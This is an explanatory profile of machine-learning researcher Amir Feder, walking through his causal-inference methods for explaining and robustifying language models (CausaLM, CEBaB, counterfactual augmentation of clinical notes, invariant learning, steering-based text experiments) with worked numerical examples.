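# Amir Feder: career and research on causality and language models

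## Who is Amir Feder, and how did his career develop?

Amir Feder is a machine-learning researcher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He applies causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect, to text and language models. He earned his doctorate at the Technion, held a postdoctoral fellowship at Columbia University, and has done research at Google alongside his university posts. His page on csauthors, a database of computer-science authors, lists at least 38 papers published between 2017 and 2026.

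### Economics, Bitcoin and basketball

Before computer science, Feder studied economics, statistics and history at Tel Aviv University, the Hebrew University and Northwestern University, according to a short biography in *קולקוויום מחלקתי 27.12.23* (2023), a notice for a departmental colloquium at Bar-Ilan University. The biography does not give years for these studies or match subjects to universities.

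In his first listed paper, *The impact of DDoS and other security shocks on Bitcoin currency exchanges* (2017), Feder, Gandal and colleagues studied Mt. Gox, then the leading exchange for the digital currency Bitcoin. In a DDoS (distributed denial-of-service) attack, many computers flood a site with traffic until ordinary users cannot reach it. Using trading records from April 2011 to November 2013, Feder and colleagues found that the number of large trades fell sharply after such attacks. The result held when they excluded data from March 2013 onwards, when Bitcoin's price first rose steeply. However, if attackers favoured busy days, some of the fall would have happened without the attacks.

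He returned to the subject during his doctorate as a co-author of *An examination of the cryptocurrency pump-and-dump ecosystem* (Hamrick, Rouhi and colleagues, 2021), a study of groups that bid up a coin together to sell it at a profit. The researchers joined the relevant channels on Telegram and Discord and identified thousands of these schemes. The price rises were modest and shrank over time, and the most successful groups were the most open about their intentions.

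Feder first worked with text in a study of basketball players, *Predicting In-game Actions from Interviews of NBA Players*, which appeared in 2019 and was published in the journal *Computational Linguistics* in 2020. Oved, Feder and Reichart tested whether what a star player says before a game helps predict how he plays in it. They gathered 2,144 transcribed interviews from the 2004–05 season to June 2018, almost all from the playoffs, and merged those that fell between the same two games. This left 1,337 interviews with 36 players. They then matched each interview to the player's figures for each quarter of the game, which produced 5,226 pairs. For each of seven measures, including points, personal fouls and the share of shots that went in, a model had to predict whether the player would finish above or below his own average. Using each player's own average allowed the model to learn from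 all 36 players at once despite their different abilities.

Their best text-only model used BERT, a language model from Google, to process each question with its answer. Over whole games, it was right 57.5 to 63.4% of the time, depending on the measure, while always guessing the more common outcome was right 50.4 to 58.9% of the time. BERT's advantage ranged from 1.9 percentage points, for the distance of three-point shots, to 7.8, for shooting success. Models that used only a player's recent statistics mostly did no better than guessing the more common outcome. For single quarters, that guess or the models without text did best on four of the seven measures. Oved and colleagues suspect that many players play little in some quarters, so "below average" is usually the right answer whatever they said beforehand.

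These are small effects on a small test set. A fifth of 1,337 interviews is about 267, so each accuracy has a standard error of around three points, and a gain of seven points on one measure is only suggestive. The model beat the guess on all seven measures, which adds some support. Oved and colleagues wrote of "evidence for the transmission of language into human actions", but prediction alone can't show that. A player with a sore knee may talk more guardedly and also shoot worse, in which case his interview predicts his shooting without influencing it.

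### The doctorate, and a newspaper example

Feder's doctoral adviser was Roi Reichart, the third author of the basketball paper, who leads a group in natural language processing (the study of how computers handle human language) at the Technion. Feder also worked closely with Uri Shalit, a specialist in causal inference there. With Reichart, Shalit and Nadav Oved, he wrote *CausaLM* (2021), a paper on explaining the decisions of language models. *CausaLM* uses one running example to set out most of the vocabulary that his later work relies on.

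A classifier labels news articles as positive or negative in sentiment, and someone wants to know whether the adjectives drive the labels. The use of positive adjectives is a *concept*, a property of the text that people can name. The politician an article discusses is also a concept. A concept is broader than a word. Feder and colleagues point out that if the politician's name were deleted, a second classifier could probably still work out from the rest of the article who it is about.

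The difference between the classifier's average scores for articles with and without positive adjectives can be a misleading measure of the adjectives' effect, because writers choose adjectives according to whom they are writing about. A liberal columnist will describe a conservative politician differently from an ally, and will also bring up different topics. The politician is a *confounder*, a factor that influences both the supposed cause (the adjectives) and the outcome (the score). Some invented figures for 200 articles illustrate the size of the problem. The scores are the average probability the classifier gives that an article is positive.

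| | With positive adjectives | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Articles about politician A | 80 articles, score 0.80 | 20 articles, score 0.70 |
| Articles about politician B | 20 articles, score 0.40 | 80 articles, score 0.30 |

Positive adjectives raise the score by only 0.10 for either politician, but simply comparing averages gives a difference of 0.34, since the 100 articles with positive adjectives average 0.72 and the other 100 average 0.38. The extra 0.24 arises because most of the articles with positive adjectives are about A, whom the classifier scores higher with or without them.

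An *intervention* sets the concept from outside. Suppose an editor put positive adjectives into all 200 articles, whoever they were about: the average score would be 0.60. If the editor took them out of all 200, it would be 0.50. The difference, 0.10, is the average *causal effect* of the adjectives on the classifier, and the usual notation for it is

E[Y | do(C = 1)] − E[Y | do(C = 0)]

where Y is the score, C is 1 if the article has positive adjectives and 0 if it has none, and E stands for the average. The "do" marks the editor's action. Without it the formula would describe the obvious test, which merely observes which articles have such adjectives already. One can get from the table to the right answer only because the politician is the sole confounder in it and because both politicians have articles of both kinds. Real articles have many more concepts than two, and nobody hands the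 researcher a complete list of them.

For a single article, the same idea leads to a *counterfactual text*, which is the article as it would have been with one concept different and everything else the same. An annotator can approximate such a text for adjectives by deleting or swapping them, though doing so is slow and expensive for a large collection. Changing the politician is much harder, because the choice of politician also affects the topics, events and other people in the article. In 2021 Feder and colleagues thought that computers could not feasibly write such texts in most cases. They instead used the *representation*, the list of numbers into which a language model converts the article before the classifier labels it, and trained a model to produce representations without the concept.

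The "patient" in this example is the classifier. Causal inference more often concerns people, and Feder has worked on both kinds of question.

### Columbia, Jerusalem and Google

By December 2023 Feder had his doctorate and was a postdoctoral fellow at Columbia's Data Science Institute, where he worked with David Blei. Blei co-invented the topic model, a statistical method for finding recurring themes in a collection of documents. Oved and colleagues had used this method to examine their basketball interviews. That month Feder gave a talk called "Causally-driven ML for Text" ("ML" is machine learning) at two Israeli universities. Benaim (2023), an organiser of the Hebrew University's computer-science colloquium, announced it there for 18 December, and Bar-Ilan hosted it online on the 27th.

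He has since joined the Hebrew University. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026), a preprint of 18 February with Feder as last author, lists his affiliation as the university's School of Computer Science and Engineering, so he moved at some point in the 26 months between the talks and the preprint. HUJI AI Hub's *Language and Cognition*, a directory of the university's AI laboratories, lists a "Feder Lab" that combines causal inference with language processing to study causal estimation from text, structured reasoning and decisions under uncertainty.

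Omri Feldman, the preprint's lead author, is one of Feder's doctoral students. He has a master's degree in economics from Paris and worked as a data scientist for more than a decade before starting the doctorate. The other two authors are Amar Venugopal of Stanford's economics department and Jann Spiess of its business school. The preprint is about experiments in which text is the treatment. For example, researchers could study which features of a comment at a Californian council meeting lead people to regard it as civil or uncivil.

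Feder's work at Google has overlapped with his university posts. While a doctoral student, he was a researcher on the company's Medical Brain team, where he developed language-processing algorithms for clinical predictions. In December 2023 he was both a visiting faculty researcher at Google Research and a fellow at Columbia. His Google Research page, *Amir Feder*, lists papers from 2021 to 2025, and many of the earlier ones are on doctors' notes. Feldman, too, is a student researcher at Google while doing a doctorate in Jerusalem.

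The Bar-Ilan biography, which has the most detail on Feder's career, does not give the year he received his doctorate or began his fellowship. On *About me*, the undated front page of his personal site, Feder still introduces himself as a PhD student and invites readers to an "upcoming" 2021 workshop. He must have completed the degree after writing that and before the talks of December 2023. His current job title is also unclear, since the HUJI AI Hub page gives only "Dr." and the Google Research page lists no job title.

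### Workshops and collaborators

Feder helped to organise the First Workshop on Causal Inference and NLP at EMNLP 2021, one of the main conferences in natural language processing. The ACL Anthology's publication list for Uri Shalit names Katherine Keith, Emaad Manzoor, Reid Pryzant and Dhanya Sridhar, among others, alongside Feder on the proceedings. Causal inference and language processing had had little to do with each other until shortly before the workshop. In *CausaLM*, accepted for publication in March 2021, Feder and colleagues wrote that the gap between causality, language processing and the study of how models reach their decisions was only starting to close.

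A tutorial followed at EMNLP 2022 in Abu Dhabi, intended to introduce causality to researchers who already knew language processing. Jin, Feder and Zhang (2022) published its abstract as *CausalNLP Tutorial*. In the same year Feder was the first author of a long survey of the field. In 2023 he helped to organise the Workshop on Spurious Correlations, Invariance and Stability at ICML, a general machine-learning conference. The workshop was not limited to text. Spurious correlations are patterns that predict the right label in the training data but fail when conditions change, as they may when a hospital uses a model trained on another hospital's records.

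Reichart has been Feder's most constant collaborator. Besides the basketball paper and *CausaLM*, they worked together on *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2022), with Guy Horowitz, Yoav Wald and Nir Rosenfeld. *In the Eye of the Beholder* uses causal models of users to make predictions more robust. At Columbia, Feder also wrote a paper with Wald, Claudia Shi, Suchi Saria and Blei on adding artificial examples to a model's training data so that it copes better with new conditions. The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2023, according to ML Anthology's *Blei, David M*.

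At Google, Feder has worked with a wider range of co-authors. Ayelet Benjamini worked with him on several of the clinical papers, including ones on finding the sections of a doctor's note and building a list of a patient's problems from many notes. Ariel Goldstein and Uri Hasson worked with him and Reichart to compare language models with brain recordings of people listening to a podcast. Goldstein also co-wrote a 2025 paper with him, Tom Sheffer, Eran Ofek and Zorik Gekhman on using a language model's confidence in its own answers to choose among them.

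## How did he propose to explain a language model's decisions?

Feder proposed measuring how much a model's output changes when one concept in its input changes and everything else stays the same. He and his co-authors set out the idea for images in 2019 and applied it to text in *CausaLM* two years later. Simpler methods did better than CausaLM in later tests, some of them his own, but researchers still use causal effects as the standard for judging explanations.

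### The causal concept effect

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) begins with a classifier that recognises bicycles and was trained on photographs in which bicycles and cars usually appear together. Editing the cars out of a photograph might hardly change the classifier's output, but a method that looks only for correlations can still give "car" as the reason for the label "bicycle".

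Their measure, the causal concept effect, is the average causal effect from the newspaper example, with f as the classifier's output and C as the presence of a concept in an image:

E[f | do(C = 1)] − E[f | do(C = 0)]

The definition assumes that one concept can change while the others stay put, which may fail when two concepts exclude each other.

Goyal and colleagues showed why the distinction matters by testing whether a network could tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. Each image contained one coloured bar. In the biased version of the data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. Because they had drawn the images themselves, they could recolour any bar and run the network again. With enough training data, the network gave the same answer whichever colour the bar was, so the causal effect of colour was zero. TCAV, an earlier method by Been Kim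 (who also co-wrote the CaCE paper) and others, scored colour at 1.0.

TCAV finds a direction inside the network that separates examples with the concept from examples without it. It then counts how often a small step in that direction would raise a class's score. When nearly all green bars are vertical, the direction for "green" probably also points towards "vertical", whether or not the network uses colour. On a balanced version of the data, TCAV correctly gave colour a score of zero.

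Real photographs are harder, because nobody can easily replace a male doctor with a female one in the same pose and clothes. Goyal and colleagues approximated such changes with a variational autoencoder, a model that learns to generate images. They warned that the generator could learn the correlations they wanted to remove, for instance by adding cars whenever they asked for bicycles.

### CausaLM step by step

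Feder and colleagues ruled out generating even approximate counterfactual versions of a text, and for some concepts human editors can't write them either. One example in *CausaLM* is a doctor's wordy style in clinical notes. Replacing long words with short ones would change a note's content as well as its style.

CausaLM works on the representations of BERT, which developers usually train first on a huge body of general text, then optionally on text closer to the task, and finally together with a classifier on labelled examples. At the optional stage, Feder and colleagues trained a second copy of BERT to "forget" the concept under study (the treated concept) and keep a likely confounder (the control concept).

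In the newspaper example, the treated concept is adjectives and the control concept is the politician. The second copy of BERT trains on four tasks at once. Two are BERT's ordinary ones, filling in hidden words and judging whether one sentence follows another. For the third, a small classifier attached to BERT predicts the politician's political orientation. For the fourth, another small classifier guesses whether a hidden word is an adjective. The loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, is

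L = L(words) + L(sentences) + L(control) − λ · L(treated)

Each term is the average error on one task, and λ sets the weight of the last one. Because of the minus sign, training adjusts BERT's parameters to increase the adjective classifier's error, while the classifier itself learns to identify adjectives. Normally, corrections from a small classifier flow back into BERT and make its representations more useful for that classifier's task. In *gradient reversal*, an extra layer multiplies the adjective classifier's corrections by −λ, so they make the representations less useful for identifying adjectives.

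The researchers then train one sentiment classifier on the original BERT and another on the altered copy, and run both on the same articles. Suppose that the first gives three classes the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the second gives (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). The effect is the sum of the absolute differences:

|0.7 − 0.5| + |0.2 − 0.1| + |0.1 − 0.4| = 0.6

The largest possible value is 2. A value of 0.6 means that 0.3 of the probability has moved, because the sum counts that 0.3 twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives. The estimate for a whole test set is the average of the values for its texts.

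### How accurate was it?

To check the estimates, Feder and colleagues needed texts with known counterfactuals. For adjectives, they deleted every word in a set of reviews that an automatic tagger marked as an adjective. For gender and race, they built the Enriched Equity Evaluation Corpus, 33,738 sentences from 42 templates, each labelled with a mood such as anger or joy. A sentence about Sara walking excitedly to the gym has one counterpart about Dan and another about Nia. They also made skewed versions of each dataset, in which the concept was correlated with certain labels. In the most skewed version, the correlation between adjectives and positive sentiment was 0.76, compared with 0.056 in the balanced one.

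| Concept and training data | True effect | CausaLM | Difference of averages | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives, balanced | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.01 | – |
| Adjectives, strong bias | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 | – |
| Gender, balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.02 | 0.313 |
| Gender, strong bias | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
| Race, balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.08 | 0.591 |
| Race, strong bias | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.19 | 0.650 |

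The "difference of averages" is the simple comparison from the newspaper example. INLP (iterative nullspace projection) removes a concept from a representation by repeatedly finding and deleting the directions that reveal it, but it does nothing to protect a control concept. (The paper prints an interval of 0.02 to 0.014 beside the 0.08 for race, so at least one of those figures must be a misprint.)

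CausaLM's estimates were close to the true effect when that effect was large, but much less accurate in relative terms when it was small. In balanced data, it estimated the effect of race at 0.046, more than three times the true value of 0.014. In a mildly biased version of the data, the true effect was larger (0.027), but the estimate was slightly smaller (0.040). Part of the excess may come from the formula. It uses absolute differences, which never cancel, so any chance disagreement between two separately trained classifiers adds to the estimate, even if the concept has no effect.

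The formula also makes the simple baseline look worse than it is. The true effect and CausaLM's estimate both take the absolute difference for each text and then average, whereas the baseline averages the predictions before taking the difference. Suppose that deleting adjectives lowers one review's probability of being positive from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises another's from 0.1 to 0.4. Each prediction moves by 0.3, but their average stays at 0.5. Some of the gap between 0.01 and 0.397 probably comes from this kind of cancellation rather than from confounding.

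The altered copy of BERT also reduced bias. Feder and colleagues trained classifiers on the most skewed data and tested them on balanced data, where the shortcut no longer worked. With the altered BERT, accuracy rose from 75.0 to 79.3% in the adjectives experiment, from 92.4 to 97.1% for gender and from 92.2 to 97.0% for race. The largest gain, from 58.4 to 74.2%, was for topics, a concept for which they had no counterfactual texts. Further training without the forgetting task did not improve accuracy in any of the four cases, so more training alone does not explain the gains.

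### The assumed causal graph

CausaLM's estimates depend on a causal graph, a diagram of which concepts influence which, that the researcher must supply. If the graph leaves out a confounder, the altered BERT may lose information about it as well as about the concept being studied, and the estimate will then include the confounder's effect. The checks in *CausaLM* can catch only some of these mistakes, because they test whether the altered BERT still carries control concepts that the researcher has named. In the experiments, accuracy on those concepts fell by 2 to 10 percentage points.

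CausaLM does not work with some causal graphs. If a patient's depression alone determines the treatment a doctor suggests, a note with the depression changed but the suggestion unchanged makes no sense. CausaLM also treats concepts as either present or absent, so it can remove gender from a representation but cannot change it from female to male, which is usually the comparison of interest.

Feder and colleagues acknowledged these limits. They replied that other explanation methods also make assumptions about how texts are produced but don't state them, and that a stated assumption can at least be challenged. That is a good reason to draw the graph, but any particular graph may still be wrong.

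### CEBaB: a test with restaurant reviews

*CausaLM* ended with a call for a dataset of natural texts with precise counterfactuals. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) supplied one. Feder was one of its eight authors, who came from the Technion, Stanford and Ghent University. They took 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable and paid crowdworkers to rewrite them with one aspect changed: food, service, ambiance or noise. A worker might turn a rude waiter into a friendly one and leave the lobster and the decor unchanged. The resulting dataset had 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people rated each text from one to five stars, and five labelled each aspect. In 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the intended change.

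In these ratings, readers gave an average of 1.84 more stars when the food changed from bad to good, and 0.72 more when the noise did. A BERT classifier's predictions rose by similar amounts, 1.90 and 0.75 stars, but they rose too much for service (1.42 stars, compared with 0.98 for readers) and ambiance (1.27, compared with 0.93).

Abraham and colleagues then asked several explanation methods to predict how a model's output would change for each edited review. Their simplest baseline looks for another real review with the desired combination of aspects and uses it in place of the counterfactual. S-Learner fits a regression from the aspect labels to the model's output and then changes one label. For a BERT classifier with five star ratings, the errors were as follows (lower is better):

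| Method | Direction of effect | Size of effect | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Matching baseline | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

CausaLM beat random guessing on direction but not on size, and the matching baseline beat it on every measure. INLP had done badly in CausaLM's own tests, but here it did better than CausaLM on two of the three measures.

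The comparison was not entirely fair to CausaLM. Unlike CausaLM, the matching baseline and S-Learner were given the direction in which the aspect would change. About two-fifths of CEBaB's pairs switch an aspect between negative and positive, a change CausaLM cannot represent. CausaLM was also designed to estimate average effects, so Abraham and colleagues had to adapt it to predict effects on single texts. They suggested that it has a further weakness because it compares the original classifier with a newly trained one, whereas INLP and the matching baseline stay closer to the model they are explaining.

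### Letting a language model write the counterfactual

By 2023, language models could write the counterfactual texts that CausaLM had been designed to do without. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023), Gat, Calderon, Feder and colleagues asked ChatGPT to change one concept in a review and hold the confounding concepts fixed. Feder was then at Columbia, and the paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024. The method needs only the explained model's labels for the original and rewritten texts, so it also works on models whose internals are inaccessible. CausaLM requires a second copy of the model and more training.

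Generating a rewrite for every explanation is slow and expensive, so Gat and colleagues also developed a matching method that is up to 1,000 times faster. During training, ChatGPT writes correct counterfactuals and deliberately wrong ones, in which some other concept has changed. A smaller model learns representations that place a review close to its correct counterfactuals and far from the wrong ones. To explain a decision about a new review, the method picks the nearest suitable text from an existing collection.

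On CEBaB, with five models including two versions of Llama 2, the average errors were:

| Method | One counterfactual | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| New matching method | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| CEBaB's matching baseline | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random match | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Written counterfactuals clearly performed best. The new matching method did modestly better than the old baseline. Much of that improvement came from averaging, since averaging ten random matches worked better than using one match from CEBaB's baseline.

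Gat and colleagues also proposed a minimum standard, *order-faithfulness*. If an explanation ranks gender above experience as an influence on a hiring model's decisions, gender must have the larger causal effect. They proved that methods based on approximate counterfactuals meet this standard, and that for any non-causal method one can construct a hidden confounder that makes it fail. The proof for counterfactual methods assumes that the approximate texts produce, on average, the same predictions as a real intervention would, which may not hold if the rewrites are poor. The researcher must also supply a causal graph, because the prompt has to list what should stay fixed.

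### A harder test in 2026

Reichart's group has since challenged the result, without Feder as a co-author. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) argue in *LIBERTy* that a good score on CEBaB may show only that a model edits reviews the way people do. CEBaB's annotators changed as little of each review as they could, and a language model given the same instructions also makes minimal edits.

Their alternative is to specify the whole process that produces a text. In one of their three datasets, equations determine how a job applicant's gender affects education and work experience, and how these affect the applicant's quality. GPT-4o then turns the values into a personal statement, using a set template and an invented persona. To make a counterfactual, the researchers change one value, recalculate everything that depends on it, and have GPT-4o rewrite the statement with the same template, persona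 and random noise. The other datasets cover disease symptoms and violence against nurses at work. Each has at least eight concepts, compared with CEBaB's four, and its texts average over 300 words.

Here the ranking reversed. Counterfactuals written by a language model had an average error of 0.55, against 0.34 for the best matching method, which compares texts using a model trained on the task itself. Even CEBaB's old baseline did better than the written counterfactuals, at 0.45. The written counterfactuals scored 0.49 on order-faithfulness, about what random signs would give, while the best matching method scored 0.74. Toker and colleagues did not test CausaLM. The most similar method they tested, LEACE, erases a concept from the representation and had an error of 0.65. They ran it only on the disease data and on open models.

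The two benchmarks define counterfactuals differently. A minimal edit changes an applicant's gender and leaves the degree and jobs alone, while LIBERTy's version also changes whatever gender affects in the equations. The prompt for the model-written counterfactuals allowed for these further changes, but the model had no access to the equations. Matching had an advantage because its candidate texts came from the same equations as the test. LIBERTy is therefore good evidence against treating a fluent rewrite as the true counterfactual, but weaker evidence that matching would work best on real CVs, where nobody knows the equations.

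Toker and colleagues also measured how strongly the models reacted to demographic concepts. They report low sensitivity in GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which they attribute to training after the main phase. Their figures for GPT-4o are mixed. Its reaction to race was 0.417 on CVs, below the true effect of 0.636, but 0.724 on workplace violence, above the true effect of 0.484 and the highest of the five models.

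None of the models in LIBERTy is current, and many newer ones write out their reasoning before they answer. This *chain of thought* may not accurately explain how the model reached its answer. Two papers from 2026 test it by intervention, the same principle that Feder applied to concepts. *RFEval* substitutes altered reasoning and checks whether the model's later reasoning or its answer changes. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool for finding concepts inside a model, to identify those active both when the model answers directly and when it reasons first. It then removes these shared concepts and measures how far the probability of the answer falls. Some of the concepts that mattered most to the answer never appeared in the written reasoning.

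## Why does he argue that language models need causal reasoning?

Feder argues that language models trained only to find correlations learn shortcuts that fail when conditions change, and that they represent text in a form scientists cannot interpret. He has developed causal methods for both problems. These methods outperformed simpler ones in most of his tests, but they depend on assumptions that data cannot fully confirm, and he tested them only on models less capable than today's.

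### The argument

Feder made the argument most fully in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021), a survey with twelve co-authors that first circulated in 2021 and was published in a journal in 2022. They argue that neural networks that learn correlations from large datasets can make mistakes in new conditions, work less well for some groups of users than for others, and be too hard to understand for high-stakes decisions. They acknowledge that their field may seem to have little need for causality, since these networks had made remarkable progress without it.

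One of their examples is a classifier that detects a disease from doctors' notes collected at several hospitals. If one hospital specialises in the disease and begins every note with the same standard paragraph, that paragraph predicts the disease in the training data. The classifier learns to rely on it and becomes less accurate at hospitals that don't use it. Relying on a pattern that only varies in strength is not a shortcut of this kind. The word "boring", for example, is a criticism of both a book and a kitchen appliance, though it may count more heavily against the book.

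In his December 2023 talks, Feder added a complaint about using correlational models in science. He wrote in the abstract that Benaim circulated in Jerusalem that the way these models represent text makes them "unsuitable for scientific inquiry", and he promised a vision of "science-ready text models". He made the same two complaints in his abstract for Bar-Ilan University. He does not discuss AI governance or large-scale risks from AI in the survey or in either abstract.

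### Two uses of causal inference with text

In the survey, Feder and colleagues divide the field into estimating causal effects from text and using causal ideas to make language models more reliable.

Their example of estimation is an online forum where posts with a female icon beside the author's name receive fewer likes. The forum's owners want to know whether the icon causes the difference. The post's topic may be a confounder, and the text reveals the topic. In other studies, the text is the outcome (do longer suspensions make a user's later posts less toxic?) or the treatment (does addressing readers as "you" make them more likely to report a post?).

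Without an experiment, researchers estimating the icon's effect must assume that they have measured every confounder and that a post could have had either icon, whatever its other properties. The second assumption, called *positivity*, is hard to satisfy with text because some posts contain phrases that almost reveal which icon the author chose, so there are no similar posts with the other icon to compare them with.

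Even a randomized experiment can break an assumption that causal inference relies on. Suppose the forum suspends users at random, then trains a model on all the later posts to classify them as toxic or harmless. Each user's toxicity score now depends partly on whether other users were suspended, which breaks the assumption of *consistency*. Researchers can avoid this by developing the measure on one part of the data and estimating the effect on another.

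The work on reliability covers prediction, fairness and explanations such as CausaLM's. In the hospital example, a reliable classifier would give the same diagnosis if another hospital had written the note about the same patient. Developers can train for this by adding counterfactual texts to the training data, but it is not always clear what such a text should change, such as whether a switch from American to British English should turn "congress" into "parliament" as well as "colors" into "colours". People who rewrite sentences to remove one shortcut may introduce another.

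### Doctors' notes as another caregiver would have written them

In *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023), Feder, Wald and colleagues ran an experiment based on the hospital example. Yoav Wald's website lists the paper as *Causal-structure Driven Augmentations for Text OOD Generalization*.

Here the shortcut is the caregiver's writing style. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, so a classifier can learn to recognise the writer instead of the illness. If the training data contained the note each caregiver would have written about each patient, style would no longer predict illness. The researchers tried to estimate those missing notes.

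If a caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it, a model that imitates that caregiver's style may add false blood-pressure readings to other patients' notes. Feder and colleagues therefore also used hospital data, such as medications and laboratory results, to match similar patients.

Their main method works on representations of notes and borrows *difference-in-differences*, a technique that compares changes over time:

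1. Take a patient for whom caregiver A wrote both the last progress note, during the stay, and the discharge summary at the end.
2. Find a similar patient whose progress note also came from A but whose discharge summary came from caregiver B.
3. Subtract the second patient's progress note from the discharge summary, number by number.
4. Add the result to the first patient's progress note.

This gives an estimate of the discharge summary that B would have written for the first patient:

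x̂₁(B) = x₁,progress + (x₂,discharge − x₂,progress)

In an invented example, each representation has two numbers. The second patient's notes went from (0.3, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.1), a change of (0.3, −0.3). Adding that change to the first patient's progress note, (0.2, 0.5), gives an estimate of (0.5, 0.2). The classifier then trains on both the real and estimated summaries, and each estimate keeps the first patient's diagnosis.

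The method assumes that, among patients with the same recorded data, the choice of caregiver is unrelated to anything else that affects the note. If B receives sicker patients for reasons missing from the records, the estimated "style" will include signs of sickness. The method also assumes that B's involvement would have changed both patients' notes by the same amount.

The researchers trained their classifiers on MIMIC-III, a collection of more than 2 million notes by about 3,500 staff at a Boston hospital, and tested them on notes from elsewhere. The underlying model was PubMed BERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical abstracts. In detecting medical conditions in the outside notes, the method raised precision (the share of detections that were right) by more than 7 percentage points and recall (the share of true cases found) by more than 8. It also did best at dividing those notes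 into sections.

Its advantage was smaller when the task was to find remaining clues to a patient's identity in notes without names and addresses. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale up to 100:

| Method | Notes from the training hospital | Notes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed BERT alone | 79.3 | 66.9 |
| Reweighting | 79.9 | 70.0 |
| Extra notes from a language model, without matching | 80.4 | 66.5 |
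| GPT-3 | 77.2 | 64.0 |
| Causal augmentation | 79.7 | 71.9 |

Reweighting, the strongest alternative to augmentation here, gives more weight to rare combinations of caregiver and diagnosis. Suppose caregiver A wrote half the notes and half the patients have pneumonia, but only 2% of the notes are A's notes on patients without it. Each of those notes gets a weight of (0.5 × 0.5) / 0.02 = 12.5. A few notes then have a large influence on the classifier, so reweighting needs a lot of data. Feder and colleagues derived a better error guarantee for augmentation, provided the estimated notes are accurate. In simulations, augmentation usually did better even with poor estimates, but reweighting outperformed augmentation with the worst estimates once the training set was large enough.

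They also tested, on restaurant reviews from CEBaB, a version in which GPT-4 rewrites the text itself. They selected reviews so that mentioning the food was strongly correlated with the rating. A simple word-count classifier was right 64% of the time, compared with 68% after reweighting and 75% with the causal rewrites. Accuracy was 70% with rewrites that matched reviews on their ratings but did not deliberately change whether they mentioned food. Part of the gap between 70% and 75% may come from quantity, because the causal method added 2,537 reviews and the matched rewrites only 926. But 1,000 rewrites without any matching lowered accuracy to 62%, so quantity alone does not help.

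### Patterns that hold in several settings

Feder and his Columbia colleagues also tried to avoid shortcuts through *invariant learning*, which doesn't require counterfactual texts. It compares several *environments*, datasets collected under different conditions, to find patterns that hold in all of them.

In *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation* (2023), Zheng, Shi and colleagues applied this to chatbots. Developers can keep a chatbot polite by generating several replies and using a classifier to discard the toxic ones. If they train the classifier on a forum where abusive posts have worse grammar, it may let through an insult written in perfect English. But if grammar predicts toxicity on Reddit and not in *New York Times* comments, a classifier that must work equally well on both cannot rely on grammar.

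Many datasets do not record where each text came from. For these, Zheng and colleagues scramble the words of each comment and train a classifier on the scrambled text. They assume that toxicity depends on word order, so anything the classifier can still predict must come from shortcuts. They then group comments with similar predictions into environments. The assumption about word order is doubtful for comments that contain slurs, because these comments are toxic in any order. Invariant classifiers held up better when the link between a shortcut and toxicity changed, but it is still unclear how strongly to enforce invariance.

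*Multi-environment Topic Models* (Sobhani, Feder and Blei, 2024) uses environments, such as television channels, to make text easier to study. An ordinary topic model may learn separate "military" topics for channels that discuss the military differently. The paper's model learns one topic with adjustments for each environment. A word's score in a topic is β + γ, where β is common to all environments and γ is the adjustment for one of them. The model converts these scores into probabilities. It pushes most adjustments towards zero, so that environments share most of their vocabulary.

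In political advertisements, the shared military topic included "veterans" and "troops". The topic also included "freedom" and "terrorists" in regions that lean Republican, and "home" in regions that lean Democratic. The model predicted unseen text, including text from new kinds of source, better than older topic models, and its causal estimates were more accurate. A researcher who asks whether military advertisements win votes needs to separate the topic from the slant of the channel.

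### Text as the treatment

A *sparse autoencoder* splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often name these features, for example "insults" or "Marxism". *Model Directions, Not Words* (Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2025), which Feder and Blei co-wrote, builds topic models from these features instead of from lists of words.

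Feldman and colleagues adapted that paper's rules for discarding unhelpful features, such as those that track punctuation or are active in most texts, and used the remaining features to design experiments. Their method starts with labelled texts, such as civil and uncivil comments at council meetings, and finds the features whose activity differs most between the two groups. A regression then selects the features that best predict the label, and a researcher chooses which of these to test.

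They *steer* a language model to produce texts with more or less of a feature, by adding the feature's direction to the model's internal activity as it writes. In one example, a resident asks a council to ban leaf blowers, and the model writes a council member's reply. Without steering, the reply supports the ban. With strong steering towards "insults", it mocks the resident's "failed attempts at relevance". With weaker steering, the reply is polite but opposes the ban, and its measured level of insult has hardly changed.

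In this example, simply comparing readers' reactions can mislead, because readers who dislike the insulting reply may be reacting to the insults or to its position on leaf blowers. Controlling for the whole representation of each reply does not solve this, because the representation includes the insults and so predicts almost perfectly which replies are insulting. Positivity therefore fails, as it did for the forum's icons.

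The researchers propose correcting this with *residualization*. They predict each number in the representation from the treatment (whether the reply is high or low in insults), subtract the prediction, and control for what is left. A simpler version rearranges the representation so that its first dimension captures the largest differences between texts, then drops that dimension. This works best for features that steer well, because for those features the treatment is concentrated in the first dimension.

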